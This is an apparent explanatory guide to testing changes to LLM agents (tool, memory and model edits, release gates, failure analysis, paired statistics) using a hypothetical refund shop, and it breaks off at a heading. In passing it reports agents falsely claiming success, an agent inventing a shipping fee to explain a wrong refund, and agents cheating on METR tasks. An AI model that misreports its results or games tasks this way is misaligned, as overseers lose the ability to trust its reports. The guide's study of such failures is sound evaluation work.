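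They also tried new descriptions on three of Netflix's internal tool servers. On one, which searches the company's chat system, failed tool calls fell from 73 to 37, but the agent completed none of the five test tasks before or after the change. Its average reward rose from 22% to 35% because the scoring formula gave unsuccessful trials partial credit for tool calls that worked.

Changes to what a tool returns can matter more than changes to its description. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate on 35 tasks fell from 89% to 51% when raw logs replaced condensed tool output. Each version ran only once, but a gap of about 13 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

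Agents also sometimes ignore tools. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave a coding agent a new search tool and an explicit instruction to call it before editing any file. The agent never called it in 51 of 88 trials. The average score was 99.5% in trials where the agent used the tool and 80.2% in the others, but this gap overstates the tool's benefit if the agent tended to skip it on harder tasks. A test for a new tool should record how often the agent uses it and on which tasks.

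### Memory edits

A single task from a clean start can't test memory. The test needs a sequence of sessions in which memory is empty only at the start, and whatever the agent saves in one session remains available in the next. For example, a customer of the shop might ask for store credit in the first session and return a different item in the second. This tests whether the agent remembers the preference without assuming it still holds.

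Outdated and false memory entries need their own test sequences. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14 between sessions, an agent that relies on its memory will promise refunds it can't give. A developer can also plant a false entry, such as a note that the customer has already proved their identity, and check that the agent verifies the customer anyway. Running the same sessions in a different order shows whether one bad early session makes the later ones worse. Jarmak adds that the code that writes memories must never have access to the expected answers, since it could save them where the agent would find them.

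Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, tested three memory systems in four configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran the agent on the full set four times with each configuration and four times without memory. In each run, the agent did the tasks one at a time in the order of each project's history, and the systems that save new memories started with an empty store. The agent solved 73.0% of tasks without memory and between 72.7% and 73.4% with it. Memory raised the cost per task by 9% with the cheapest system and 293% with the most expensive.

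Comparing single runs could have made any of these systems look useful. On average, a run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a baseline run failed, and failed 15 to 21 that it solved. But when two baseline runs were compared, each also solved about 18 tasks that the other failed, so a developer who credited memory with the 20 newly solved tasks would have mistaken noise for a benefit.

Xu and colleagues then used a model grader to follow each memory entry through the transcripts. Most entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agent didn't use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Among the 16 entries that did harm, the evidence contradicted only three. Others were irrelevant, such as notes on a different bug that sent the agent to the wrong part of the code. Checking the store for false statements would have missed most of the damage. Tracing failures back to entries works better. In one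 system, two entries accounted for seven of the ten harmful uses, and a team could delete those two.

Every run used the same order of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much order matters. Programming tasks may also gain less from memory than conversations with returning customers do. However, *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that the number of records a memory system retrieved was only weakly related to progress on the task, with correlations of 0.24 for one system and 0.16 for another.

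### Model upgrades

A new model responds differently to the same prompt, passages, tool descriptions and memories, so a model upgrade calls for all of the tests above. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave extra tools to agents that operate a desktop computer and tested them on 309 tasks, changing only the model. The tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before acting, and lowered that of a non-reasoning model. The non-reasoning model invented tool names, and it wrongly reported success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model.

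The shop should first change only the model, then adapt the prompt as a separate change. The first comparison is a little unfair to the new model, because the developers wrote the prompt to suit the old one, but it shows which behaviour the upgrade breaks. That would be harder to see if the prompt changed at the same time. An upgrade is also a good time to test removing each line of the prompt, since some instructions may correct mistakes that the new model no longer makes. The grader's model should stay the same throughout.

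### What to run, and when

Running everything after every edit would be slow, and developers would start saving up edits to avoid the wait. The usual answer is to run a few quick checks constantly and larger sets less often. The shop could arrange its tests like this, with three minutes per trial and ten trials at a time:

| When | What runs | Time and cost | What stops the change |
|---|---|---|---|
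| Every edit | Ten checks of a single step, such as the first tool call | A minute or so | A check that keeps failing |
| Before merging | 30 tasks, mostly from the regression suite | 9 minutes, $12 | A stable task that keeps failing, or any forbidden action |
| Every night | All 100 tasks on the merged version | 30 minutes, $40 | Nothing, but a fall starts an investigation |
| Before release | All 100 tasks on baseline and candidate, in repeated trials | 1 hour and $80 per round | A failure at the promotion gate |

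The 30 tasks should cover the agent's most common jobs, its forbidden actions and past failures that reached customers. The developer then adds a few tasks for the component that changed. A memory edit needs at least one sequence of sessions, and a retrieval edit needs questions whose answers are in the documents. According to Barking Iguana, thirty cases can reveal that something has broken but can't distinguish a two-point decline from noise.

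The nightly run also catches changes that no developer made. In Barking Iguana's example, an overnight update splits the returns policy into different passages, and the score for how faithful answers are to the documents drops from 0.92 to 0.86, although nobody has touched the agent for nine days. Tests that run only when someone submits an edit would have missed the drop. The nightly run would cost the shop $40 a night, or about $1,200 a month.

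### Whether a failed evaluation should block

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends adding an evaluation stage to the release pipeline. The team sets thresholds for task completion, invented statements and tool choice, and the pipeline blocks any version that misses them. AWS argues that unit tests can't detect these regressions and that manual releases let people skip steps. It also warns that thresholds that are too loose let bad versions through, while those that are too tight delay legitimate work. It therefore recommends starting from the current baseline and tightening the thresholds as the agent's record improves.

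Mullen and Gunderman prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs. They worry more about blocking harmless changes, because developers who can't merge them will stop adjusting prompts or trying new models.

Suppose each of the shop's 80 regression tasks passes 99% of the time, independently of the others. A harmless edit would pass all 80 with probability 0.99^80, or about 45%, so a rule that blocks an edit after any failure would block more than half of harmless edits.

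But the two guides mostly cover different stages. AWS describes the step before production, where a mistake reaches customers and a longer evaluation is worth the wait. Mullen and Gunderman describe a developer submitting one change. They also say little about a drawback of watching trends. A bad edit stays in the shared version until the trend becomes visible, and by then developers have added other edits on top of it.

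Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, combines the approaches. According to its guide, a developer who writes a new behavioural test runs it at least three times and labels it "usually passes". The label can change to "always passes" only after nightly results show that the test is stable. According to a developer's note on a Gemini CLI (2026) code change, only the "always passes" tests run automatically when someone submits a change. Under Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy*, any failure in the required automated checks is a reason not to release.

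The shop can follow the same pattern. A prompt template that no longer loads or a tool definition that the harness can't read should block the merge immediately, because neither failure depends on chance. A single refund to an unverified customer should also block it, under limits that a later section sets. For other regression tasks, the harness can rerun a failure twice and block the merge only if the agent fails all three times. Results from the capability suite, component scores such as passages found, and small differences between model-graded scores should trigger a review but not block the merge.

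Rerunning failures removes nearly all the false alarms in the example above, but it also lets some harmful edits through. If an edit lowers one task's pass rate from 99% to 70%, the agent will fail three times in a row only 2.7% of the time, so the edit will almost certainly merge. The shop is likely to notice the drop in the nightly record, because the task should fail about three times over the next ten nightly runs, while a healthy task would fail about once in a hundred runs.

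## Reading failures one by one

Suppose the shop runs the candidate with the order-number sentence on all 100 tasks. It passes 84, compared with 80 for the baseline, which looks like a modest improvement. Task by task, the results are:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 74 | 6 |
| Baseline fails | 10 | 10 |

The candidate fixed ten tasks and broke six. Four of the six involve a customer who has lost the order number. The shop's refund rules let these customers identify themselves by email address and postcode, but the candidate keeps asking for the number until the conversation ends. In the fifth, the customer mistypes the order number and the candidate refunds $35 to a stranger. In the sixth, the candidate issues the correct refund, but the task still fails.

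A candidate that fixed four tasks and broke none would also score 84, and the shop could probably release it. The total also gives the payment to a stranger the same weight as any other failed task. (Whether ten fixes and six losses differ by more than chance is a matter for the next section.)

### Deciding on flips instead of the total

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) builds a release process around flips. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, improves another agent in rounds. In each round, the current version attempts a set of development tasks, and code scores the results where it can. A second model then reads each transcript along with the success criteria and any scores, but it doesn't see the agent's prompt or code. It describes only the visible failure, such as "wrong order of actions", without guessing at the cause or suggesting a fix.

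The coding agent next writes and runs short scripts that count these symptoms, look for the conditions that trigger them and pull examples. It uses the results to make one candidate and states which symptoms the candidate should remove. The candidate then attempts the same tasks, and the gate checks how many tasks the candidate fixed, how many it broke and whether the fixes match the stated aim. Zhang sets no fixed thresholds.

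On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the gate accepted eight of eleven candidates. These four rounds show how it differs from a rule based on the total:

| Round | Fixed | Broke | Net change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 28 | +14 | Rejected |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | +14 | Accepted |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | −6 | Rejected |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Rejected |

Rounds 3 and 5 had the same net gain, but the round 3 candidate broke seven times as many tasks, and its fixes matched its stated aim much less closely. A rule requiring a higher total would also have rejected rounds 7 and 11, so using flips changed only one decision in eleven.

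The whole process raised success from 54% to 73.5% on StableToolBench, from 17% to 35.5% on the web tasks of WebArena, and from 15% to 30% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures compare the final agent with the first one, so they don't isolate the effect of the gate. For that, Zhang removed or changed one part of the process at a time on WebArena:

| Version of the process | Held-out score | Development score | Fixed | Broke |
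|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full process | 34.2% | 78.5% | 214 | 18 |
| No flip gate | 35.0% | 81.0% | 230 | 95 |
| No diagnostic scripts | 31.8% | 74.0% | 150 | 22 |
| Reviewer sees the agent's prompt and code | 32.5% | 83.5% | 205 | 40 |

Without the gate, the agent broke five times as many tasks during development but finished with a slightly higher score on the held-out tasks. The gate therefore made the agent more stable between versions, which matters to its users, but did not produce a better final agent. Zhang also reports four "bad releases" without the gate and none with it, but defines a bad release as one that breaks more than a set number of tasks, which the gate is designed to prevent.

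Zhang also reports no repeated trials, so some of the flips are probably due to chance. The counts are hard to reconcile too. All four versions began with the same agent and tasks, yet the full process ended with a lower development score than the version without a gate, despite having more net fixes (196 versus 135). The comparison between rounds 3 and 5 still shows what a total can hide, but the experiment is weak support for any particular gate.

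In the last row, where the reviewing model could see how the agent was built, the development score rose, the held-out score fell and the number of broken tasks doubled. A developer who reads a transcript with the edit in mind may make a similar mistake, so it seems sensible to write down what the agent did before looking at the edit.

### Finding the first wrong step

The shop's developer reads the candidate's transcripts for all six tasks that went from pass to fail, each beside the baseline's transcript of the same task, to find where the two diverge. The developer then samples the other groups: four of the ten tasks that went from fail to pass, four of the ten that both versions failed, and six of the 74 that both passed. Reading these 20 candidate transcripts takes two hours, at six minutes each. The developer does not read transcripts from the held-out set, and a later section explains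 why.

For a team with no record of its failures, Jarmak suggests reading the 20 most recent ones from start to finish, then widening the sample to about 100 varied transcripts. The figure of 100 comes from practitioners' advice, not a measurement. Jarmak recommends taking free-form notes at first, because starting with ready-made categories tends to mean counting whatever is easy to extract, such as tool errors, and missing the decisions that led to them.

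Each note should identify the first wrong step that changed the course of the trial. In the shop's fifth flip, the customer types order number 10482 instead of 10428. The agent opens order 10482, which belongs to someone else, and refunds $35 for a kettle. When the customer asks why the refund isn't $60, the agent invents a deduction for shipping.

The agent's first wrong step was failing to check that the order belonged to the customer. Jarmak's test is to imagine one step corrected, with everything before it unchanged, and ask whether the failure could still have happened in the same way. If the agent had made that check, it wouldn't have made the payment. The invented deduction is the most obvious error, and a developer might respond by telling the agent never to make up fees, but an honest explanation of the $35 would still have left the money with a stranger. The typing mistake came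 before the missing check, but it is part of the task, and the agent is supposed to cope with it.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough information to decide. If it records that the agent opened the order but not what the order tool returned, nobody can tell whether the agent had the customer's name to check. Jarmak would leave such a case unresolved, note what was missing and make sure future runs record it.

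### Agent, task, grader or environment

A failed trial doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 122 to be genuine. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a successful result, in seven the task was broken or impossible, and five remained unclear. Grader and task errors therefore accounted for about 15% of the recorded failures (95% interval 10% to 22%).

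In one case, an agent correctly listed five recommended books, but the grader still failed it. Another task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of failures that were wrongly recorded varied with the grading method. Dong and colleagues found none among 24 failures from WorkArena, where code checks database records, but five among 23 from WebArena, where the grader often compares text. These samples are too small to estimate either rate reliably.

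The shop's sixth flip is a grader fault. The refund has the right amount and recipient, but the grader also requires the reason to be "damaged", and the agent wrote "arrived broken". If the payment service had been offline, the environment would have been at fault. When the cause isn't obvious, Jarmak suggests changing just one of the agent, the harness or the environment and seeing whether the failure persists.

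Telling a task's faults from the agent's is harder. Under the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the agent is at fault if it ignores a requirement in the instructions or runs out of time because its approach is inefficient, and the task is at fault if the agent would have to guess what the tests check. Both can be at fault at once, so an agent's mistake doesn't prove that the task is sound.

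Details missing from task descriptions seem to be a common cause of unfair failures. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by a model grader on programming tasks and judged five to be wrong. All five were failing verdicts on tasks whose descriptions left out something the grader required, such as a particular set of permitted values.

Reading failures can also reveal faults in the tasks that inspecting them does not. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a programming benchmark, a model compared each task's instructions, tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. Four agent configurations then attempted every task, and another model read each failure and attributed it to the agent or the task. This second review flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had not flagged. In all, the revision repaired or removed 480 tasks.

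### Low scores caused by the test

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, and later scored 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's maintainers, explains the difference. Replacing the maintainers' harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Correcting the grades of eight tasks and removing a ninth raised it to 95%.

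More than two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the less restrictive harness. Because the harness is part of the agent, that was a real improvement in the agent, but the original 42% was a poor measure of what the model could do. The effect also varied by model, and the maintainers don't know why. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the old harness.

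Some of the grading errors came from how the maintainers set the range of accepted answers. They had run each paper's code three times and based the range on the variation between runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and even tiny differences were marked wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The ninth task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

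These faults were easy to miss when the best agents scored about 20%, because most failures were genuine. A stronger agent has fewer genuine failures and finds more solutions the graders don't expect, so the remaining failures are worth reading again after a model upgrade. If the shop corrects a grader, it should regrade the saved trials of both versions, since regrading only the candidate's failures would favour the candidate.

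METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, found that some of its tasks penalised agents for following instructions. According to Anthropic, several tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude followed the instruction and failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's update to its task collection, removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat.

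The right verdict can also depend on what the business wants. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer. A real airline might object to the loophole, in which case it would have to rewrite the policy. Otherwise, the expected answer would have to change. A developer reading the transcript can point out the loophole, but somebody responsible for the policy has to decide whether to allow it.

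### Reading passes too

Anyone who reads only failures will find graders that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on a system that generates graders for agent tasks, also audits the official graders of existing benchmarks. For one benchmark, the researchers removed one piece from the correct patch for each of 106 programming tasks, and 36 of the incomplete patches still received full marks.

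Agents can also cheat. According to a July 2026 article in eWeek, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks 11.3 hours long if attempts classed as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours long if they count as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious transcripts, which several human reviewers then check before METR changes any scores.

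An agent can pass a task for the wrong reason without cheating. One of the ten tasks that the shop's candidate fixed involves a customer whose 30 days have run out, so the correct outcome is no refund. The baseline paid the refund anyway. The candidate passes only because the customer has no order number and the conversation never reaches the refund. Once the developer corrects the order-number sentence, this task may well fail again.

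### Grouping causes and adding tasks

After reading the transcripts, the developer groups the failures by cause. Jarmak suggests using five to ten groups and counting each failed trial once, under its first wrong step, so that a long trial with four visible errors doesn't count four times. For the shop, four of the six flips have the same cause, so a single change to the new sentence may fix all four.

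Grouping failures can also show which part of an agent needs work. Of the 122 genuine failures in Dong and colleagues' review, the largest group was 36 in which the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results. Only 17 failures came from carrying out a sensible plan badly, such as by clicking the wrong button. Teaching these agents to notice when nothing had changed would therefore have helped much more than teaching them to click more accurately.

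A group's size doesn't determine its priority, though. Only one of the shop's six flips is a payment to a stranger, but it matters more than the other five combined.

Each confirmed fault in the agent should lead to a new task unless the task set already covers it. The shop has a task with a mistyped order number, but a developer could make that one task pass without solving the general problem, so the shop adds a customer who gives a friend's order number and another who gives the number of their own earlier order. The agent should not refund the friend's purchase to the first customer. It should ask the second customer which order they mean and then refund that one. For the grader fault, the developer corrects the check on the refund reason and doesn't add a task.

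### Whether a model can do the reading

Two hours per candidate is manageable for the shop, but a team that tests ten candidates a day can't read 200 transcripts. Models can read them quickly, but they often misidentify the first wrong step. Jarmak cites a 2025 study of failures in multi-agent systems. The best automatic method in that study found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. In another study from that year, the best model located the faults in 11% of 148 transcripts.

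Newer models are better but still unreliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the benchmark behind the 14.2% figure. Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 50.8% of short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 35.7% of longer ones, which averaged 29. Opus 4.8 did slightly better on the longer ones (39.3%), but the percentages suggest a sample of only 28, so the difference is probably a single transcript. Opus 5 named the responsible agent in 82.1% of the longer transcripts. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, because one agent may take many steps, and it doesn't help when a system has only one agent.

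Much higher scores are suspect because researchers often create test cases by inserting an error into a run, which can leave clues that real failures lack. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 such runs and found that in all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore located the error in 99.7% of the runs.

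Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. General-purpose models without this training scored only 56% to 59%, but lost at most nine points. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that used only the words in each step found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. A team should therefore test an automatic labeller on its own agent's real failures before using it.

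Models seem better at broader judgments. When two models read all 150 failures in Dong and colleagues' study, their kappa was 0.71 on whether each failure was genuine but only 0.41 on what had gone wrong. Jarmak cites a study in which the best model reached 0.76 against human labels for the type of failure, but points out that agreement on a label doesn't prove the label identifies the cause.

People aren't a perfect standard either. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the failures in Dong and colleagues' study, including all those the models had disagreed on. One group considered 13.5% of the failures wrong and the other 20.2%. The models also changed some of their verdicts when they had no screenshots, 12 for one model and 13 for the other, so a team should give both human and model readers the full record.

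Jarmak's solution is to let models sort transcripts and suggest causes, but to have a named person confirm any cause that leads to a repair, the removal of a task or a change in a reported result. Code can do some of the sorting. Dong and colleagues suggest flagging runs in which an agent repeats an action while the screen stays the same, though they haven't tested this check. Suspected grader faults are easier to confirm, by giving the grader a reference solution or a deliberately wrong one. The *Veritas* audit used such tests to confirm faults in 27 of the 82 graders it examined on one benchmark.

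How much the developer must read depends more on the number of flips than on the size of the evaluation set. If the shop had 1,000 tasks and a candidate broke eight of them, the developer would still start by reading those eight transcripts.

### Chance flips and grave failures

When a task flips from pass to fail, the edit may not be the cause. If both versions pass a task 80% of the time, the baseline will pass and the candidate will fail in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of comparisons. Tasks that an agent passes only some of the time are common. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

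If a model graded the task, the easiest check is to grade the same transcript again. *Veritas* regraded 500 tasks on another benchmark with identical input, and the verdict changed on 72 of them. If the failure stands, the developer reruns the task with both versions. The new comparison should exclude the original two results. The developer picked the task because the baseline had passed and the candidate had failed, so including those results would make the candidate look worse than it is.

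Suppose the shop runs each of the six tasks five more times with each version, for 60 trials and $24, before correcting the grader:

| Flipped tasks | Baseline passes | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost order number (four tasks) | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Reason for the refund | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Payment to a stranger | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The edit almost certainly caused the first group of failures. The result of the refund-reason task depends on how the agent happens to word the reason, so the change in that result is little evidence about either version. The candidate handled the mistyped order number correctly in all five new trials, so the developer could reasonably stop investigating if the fault is minor.

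A payment to the wrong person needs more investigation. Even if the candidate made this mistake in one trial out of ten, it would pass five trials in a row 59% of the time (0.9^5). The first transcript also proves that the mistake is possible, whichever version is more prone to it. The developer looks at the payment tool and finds that it accepts any valid order number without checking whose order it is. The baseline usually asked for an email address first, which hid the weakness.

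The shop holds back the candidate. The developer makes the payment tool refuse any order that doesn't belong to the verified customer, then rewrites the new sentence so that customers can give their email address and postcode instead of an order number. The developer then tests each edit separately against the baseline.

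## Telling a real change from run-to-run noise

Rerunning the six broken tasks showed which failures the order-number sentence had caused. The candidate passed 84 of 100 tasks and the baseline passed 80, so the shop also wants to know whether the candidate is better overall. That depends on how much the score varies between runs of the same agent. The shop has already held this candidate back because of the payment to a stranger, but the same calculation applies to any candidate.

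### How far identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token), and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 trials. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. A developer who runs each version once could therefore see a gain of two or three points when nothing has improved.

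Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the provider batches requests, can change which token ranks first, and the model then continues from different text. In one pair of trials at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens matched, then one trial continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first trial, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that tests at temperature 0 but releases at another temperature isn't measuring the performance its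 customers will get.

An agent can pass about the same number of tasks in each run even when many individual results change. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026), an agent that controls a simulated robot arm attempted the same 51 tasks three times and passed 30, 30 and 31. But 20 of the 51 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. On average, about 26% of the tasks changed result between any two runs.

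Other agents are more predictable. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 every time, passed 10 every time, and had mixed results on only 35. The shop can measure how much its own agent's results vary by running the baseline twice. If the two runs differ on 12 tasks, it is not unusual for a candidate to differ from the baseline on 16.

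When a comparison rests on a single task, noise can put the wrong agent ahead. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores for the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. For agents whose models have been retrained, Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, estimate that a typical published improvement would look like a decline about a third of the time if measured in a single run.

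A model grader adds its own noise. Ma and colleagues graded the same transcripts three times and got success rates of 41.5%, 40.4% and 41.9% for one agent. The standard deviations from regrading were 0.8 and 0.95 points for two agents, similar to the 0.7 and 1.2 points from rerunning agents. A team can measure this part of the noise cheaply by regrading saved transcripts instead of paying for new trials.

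Jarmak describes a configuration that scored 0.054 higher than the baseline on a family of five tasks, helped by a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three new runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035, and the two tied on that task every time. Most of the original lead came from an unusually low baseline score.

### Comparing the versions task by task

The two versions had the same result on 84 of the shop's 100 tasks, so those tasks don't favour either version. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the other 16, of which the candidate passed ten and failed six.

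If the edit made no difference on balance, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of six or fewer losses among 16 flips is about 23%. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives the p-value:

p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + … + C(16,6)] / 2^16 ≈ 0.45

(C(16,6) is the number of ways to choose 6 flips from 16.) A split at least this uneven would occur in nearly half the comparisons where the edit made no difference on balance, so the shop hasn't shown an improvement. With 16 flips, it would need at least 13 gains to get a p-value below 0.05.

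A high p-value doesn't show that the versions are equal, either. For that the shop needs an interval for the difference. With 100 tasks, each task counts for one percentage point, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

4 ± 1.96 × √(10 + 6 − (10 − 6)²/100) = 4 ± 7.8

The interval runs from −3.8 to +11.8 points. The candidate could plausibly be slightly worse than the baseline or a great deal better.

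Suppose the shop had ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 100 tasks. The calculation would then be:

4 ± 1.96 × √((80 × 20 + 84 × 16)/100) = 4 ± 10.6

The unpaired interval, from −6.6 to +14.6, is about a third wider than the paired one from the same trials. Some tasks are hard for both versions and others are easy for both. The unpaired formula counts this variation in difficulty as uncertainty about the difference between versions, which the paired formula removes by comparing the versions on each task.

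The pairing is valid only if both versions faced the same task. Jarmak rejected one of their own designs because one version received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, even though the task names matched.

If the shop runs three trials of each task, it should average each task's results before comparing the 100 pairs of averages. Treating them as 300 independent pairs would make the result look more certain than it is. Yang and Xu use a *bootstrap* to estimate how much the difference varies. They draw tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, and do this 2,000 times.

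The p-value of 0.45 also applies only to the balance of gains and losses. The reruns showed that the edit did real damage for customers who had lost their order numbers, even though the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

### Ruling out a loss that matters

Many edits aren't meant to raise the score. A shorter prompt may be meant to save money, and the order-number sentence was meant to stop refunds against the wrong order. For edits like these, the shop mainly needs to know that the agent hasn't become much worse at everything else.

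The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss on a measure that the team will accept, fixed before the test. If the shop sets it at 5 points, a candidate meets the margin when its whole interval lies above −5. The lower end of the paired interval is −3.8, so the shop can rule out a loss of more than 5 points, even though the same 200 trials don't show an improvement. The lower end of the unpaired interval is −6.6, so the shop could not rule out that loss if it ignored the pairing.

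The shop has to choose the margin itself, because no formula can determine it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists as a limit of its method that users must define an acceptable gap themselves, often with expert knowledge. The shop can start by estimating how a loss would affect its customers. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and they resemble the test tasks, a 5-point loss means 500 more failures a month. A margin chosen after seeing the results is worthless, because someone who has seen a result of −3.8 points can always choose a margin of 4 points to let the change pass.

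A change can stay within a margin on the total and still harm a particular group of customers, as the lost order numbers show. Such a margin is also unsuitable for payments to strangers, where a real risk remains even after a run with no violations. The next section explains how large that risk is.

The candidate was also a little lucky to meet the margin. If an edit changes the result on 16% of tasks but has no net effect, the lower end of the interval is above −5 only when the observed difference is at least about +3 points, which happens in about a quarter of comparisons. With 100 tasks and one trial of each, a 5-point margin would stop most harmless edits, so the shop needs a wider margin or a larger test.

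### How large the test has to be

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Jarmak advises choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision, then calculating the size of the test, all before the first trial. For a paired comparison with one trial per task, a false-alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the approximate number of tasks is:

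tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of tasks that flip / difference²

With 16% of tasks flipping and $0.40 a trial, the shop would need:

| Real difference | Tasks | Cost of running both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 125 | $100 |
| 5 points | 500 | $400 |
| 4 points | 780 | $630 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | $2,500 |

The existing 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. If the candidate really is 4 points better, the shop's test had little chance of showing it.

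Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many complete runs of a fixed set of tasks each version needs:

runs = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation between runs / difference]²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. At the prices Shi and colleagues report for one pass over the same 500 tasks, running two versions nine times each would cost roughly $13,000 to $17,000. The agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested are much weaker than current ones, so a team should use its own standard deviation in the formula.

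Even large differences can take many runs to detect when there is just one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell apart the agents they compared. When they switched to a larger model, the average gain over 156 runs was 7.1 standard errors, far beyond chance. But if they had compared just one run of each model, the smaller model would have come out ahead 28% of the time.

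A decision rule that requires an improvement can still accept many changes that passed only by chance. In Yang and Xu's robot study, a model repeatedly rewrites the agent's harness. Each harness is tested on 72 validation trials (24 tasks, three trials each), and the procedure keeps a rewrite if it passes at least three more trials than the current harness with no more unsafe trials. With a 26% chance of a different result in each pair of trials, chance alone moves the difference in total passes by about √(72 × 0.26) = 4.3. A rewrite with no effect therefore meets the three-pass requirement about 28% of the time. Requiring at least eight more passes instead of three would cut this to about 4%, but would also discard more rewrites that help a little. Yang and Xu chose the loose rule deliberately and base their claims on separate tasks that the procedure never uses. The shop could do the same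 during early development, but not at the promotion gate.

The same study shows why the whole process has to be repeated, including the steps before the test. Yang and Xu also let the model rewrite its own instructions for improving harnesses. Harnesses made with the new instructions passed 112 of 144 trials, compared with 83 for the old ones, and the 90% interval for the gain was 19 to 40 passes. But in an earlier attempt, harnesses made with almost identical old instructions had scored 117. The 83 was low because one of the two improvement runs happened to produce a poor harness. The interval accounted for differences between tasks but not between improvement runs. In a fresh comparison with three improvement runs for each set of instructions, the new instructions still did better, but the p-values were 0.15 and 0.10 on two sets of unseen tasks.

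Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they find. As Jarmak points out, only unusually large estimates reach significance when a test has low power. If the shop's 100 tasks show a significant gain of 12 points, the true gain is probably smaller.

### More trials or more tasks

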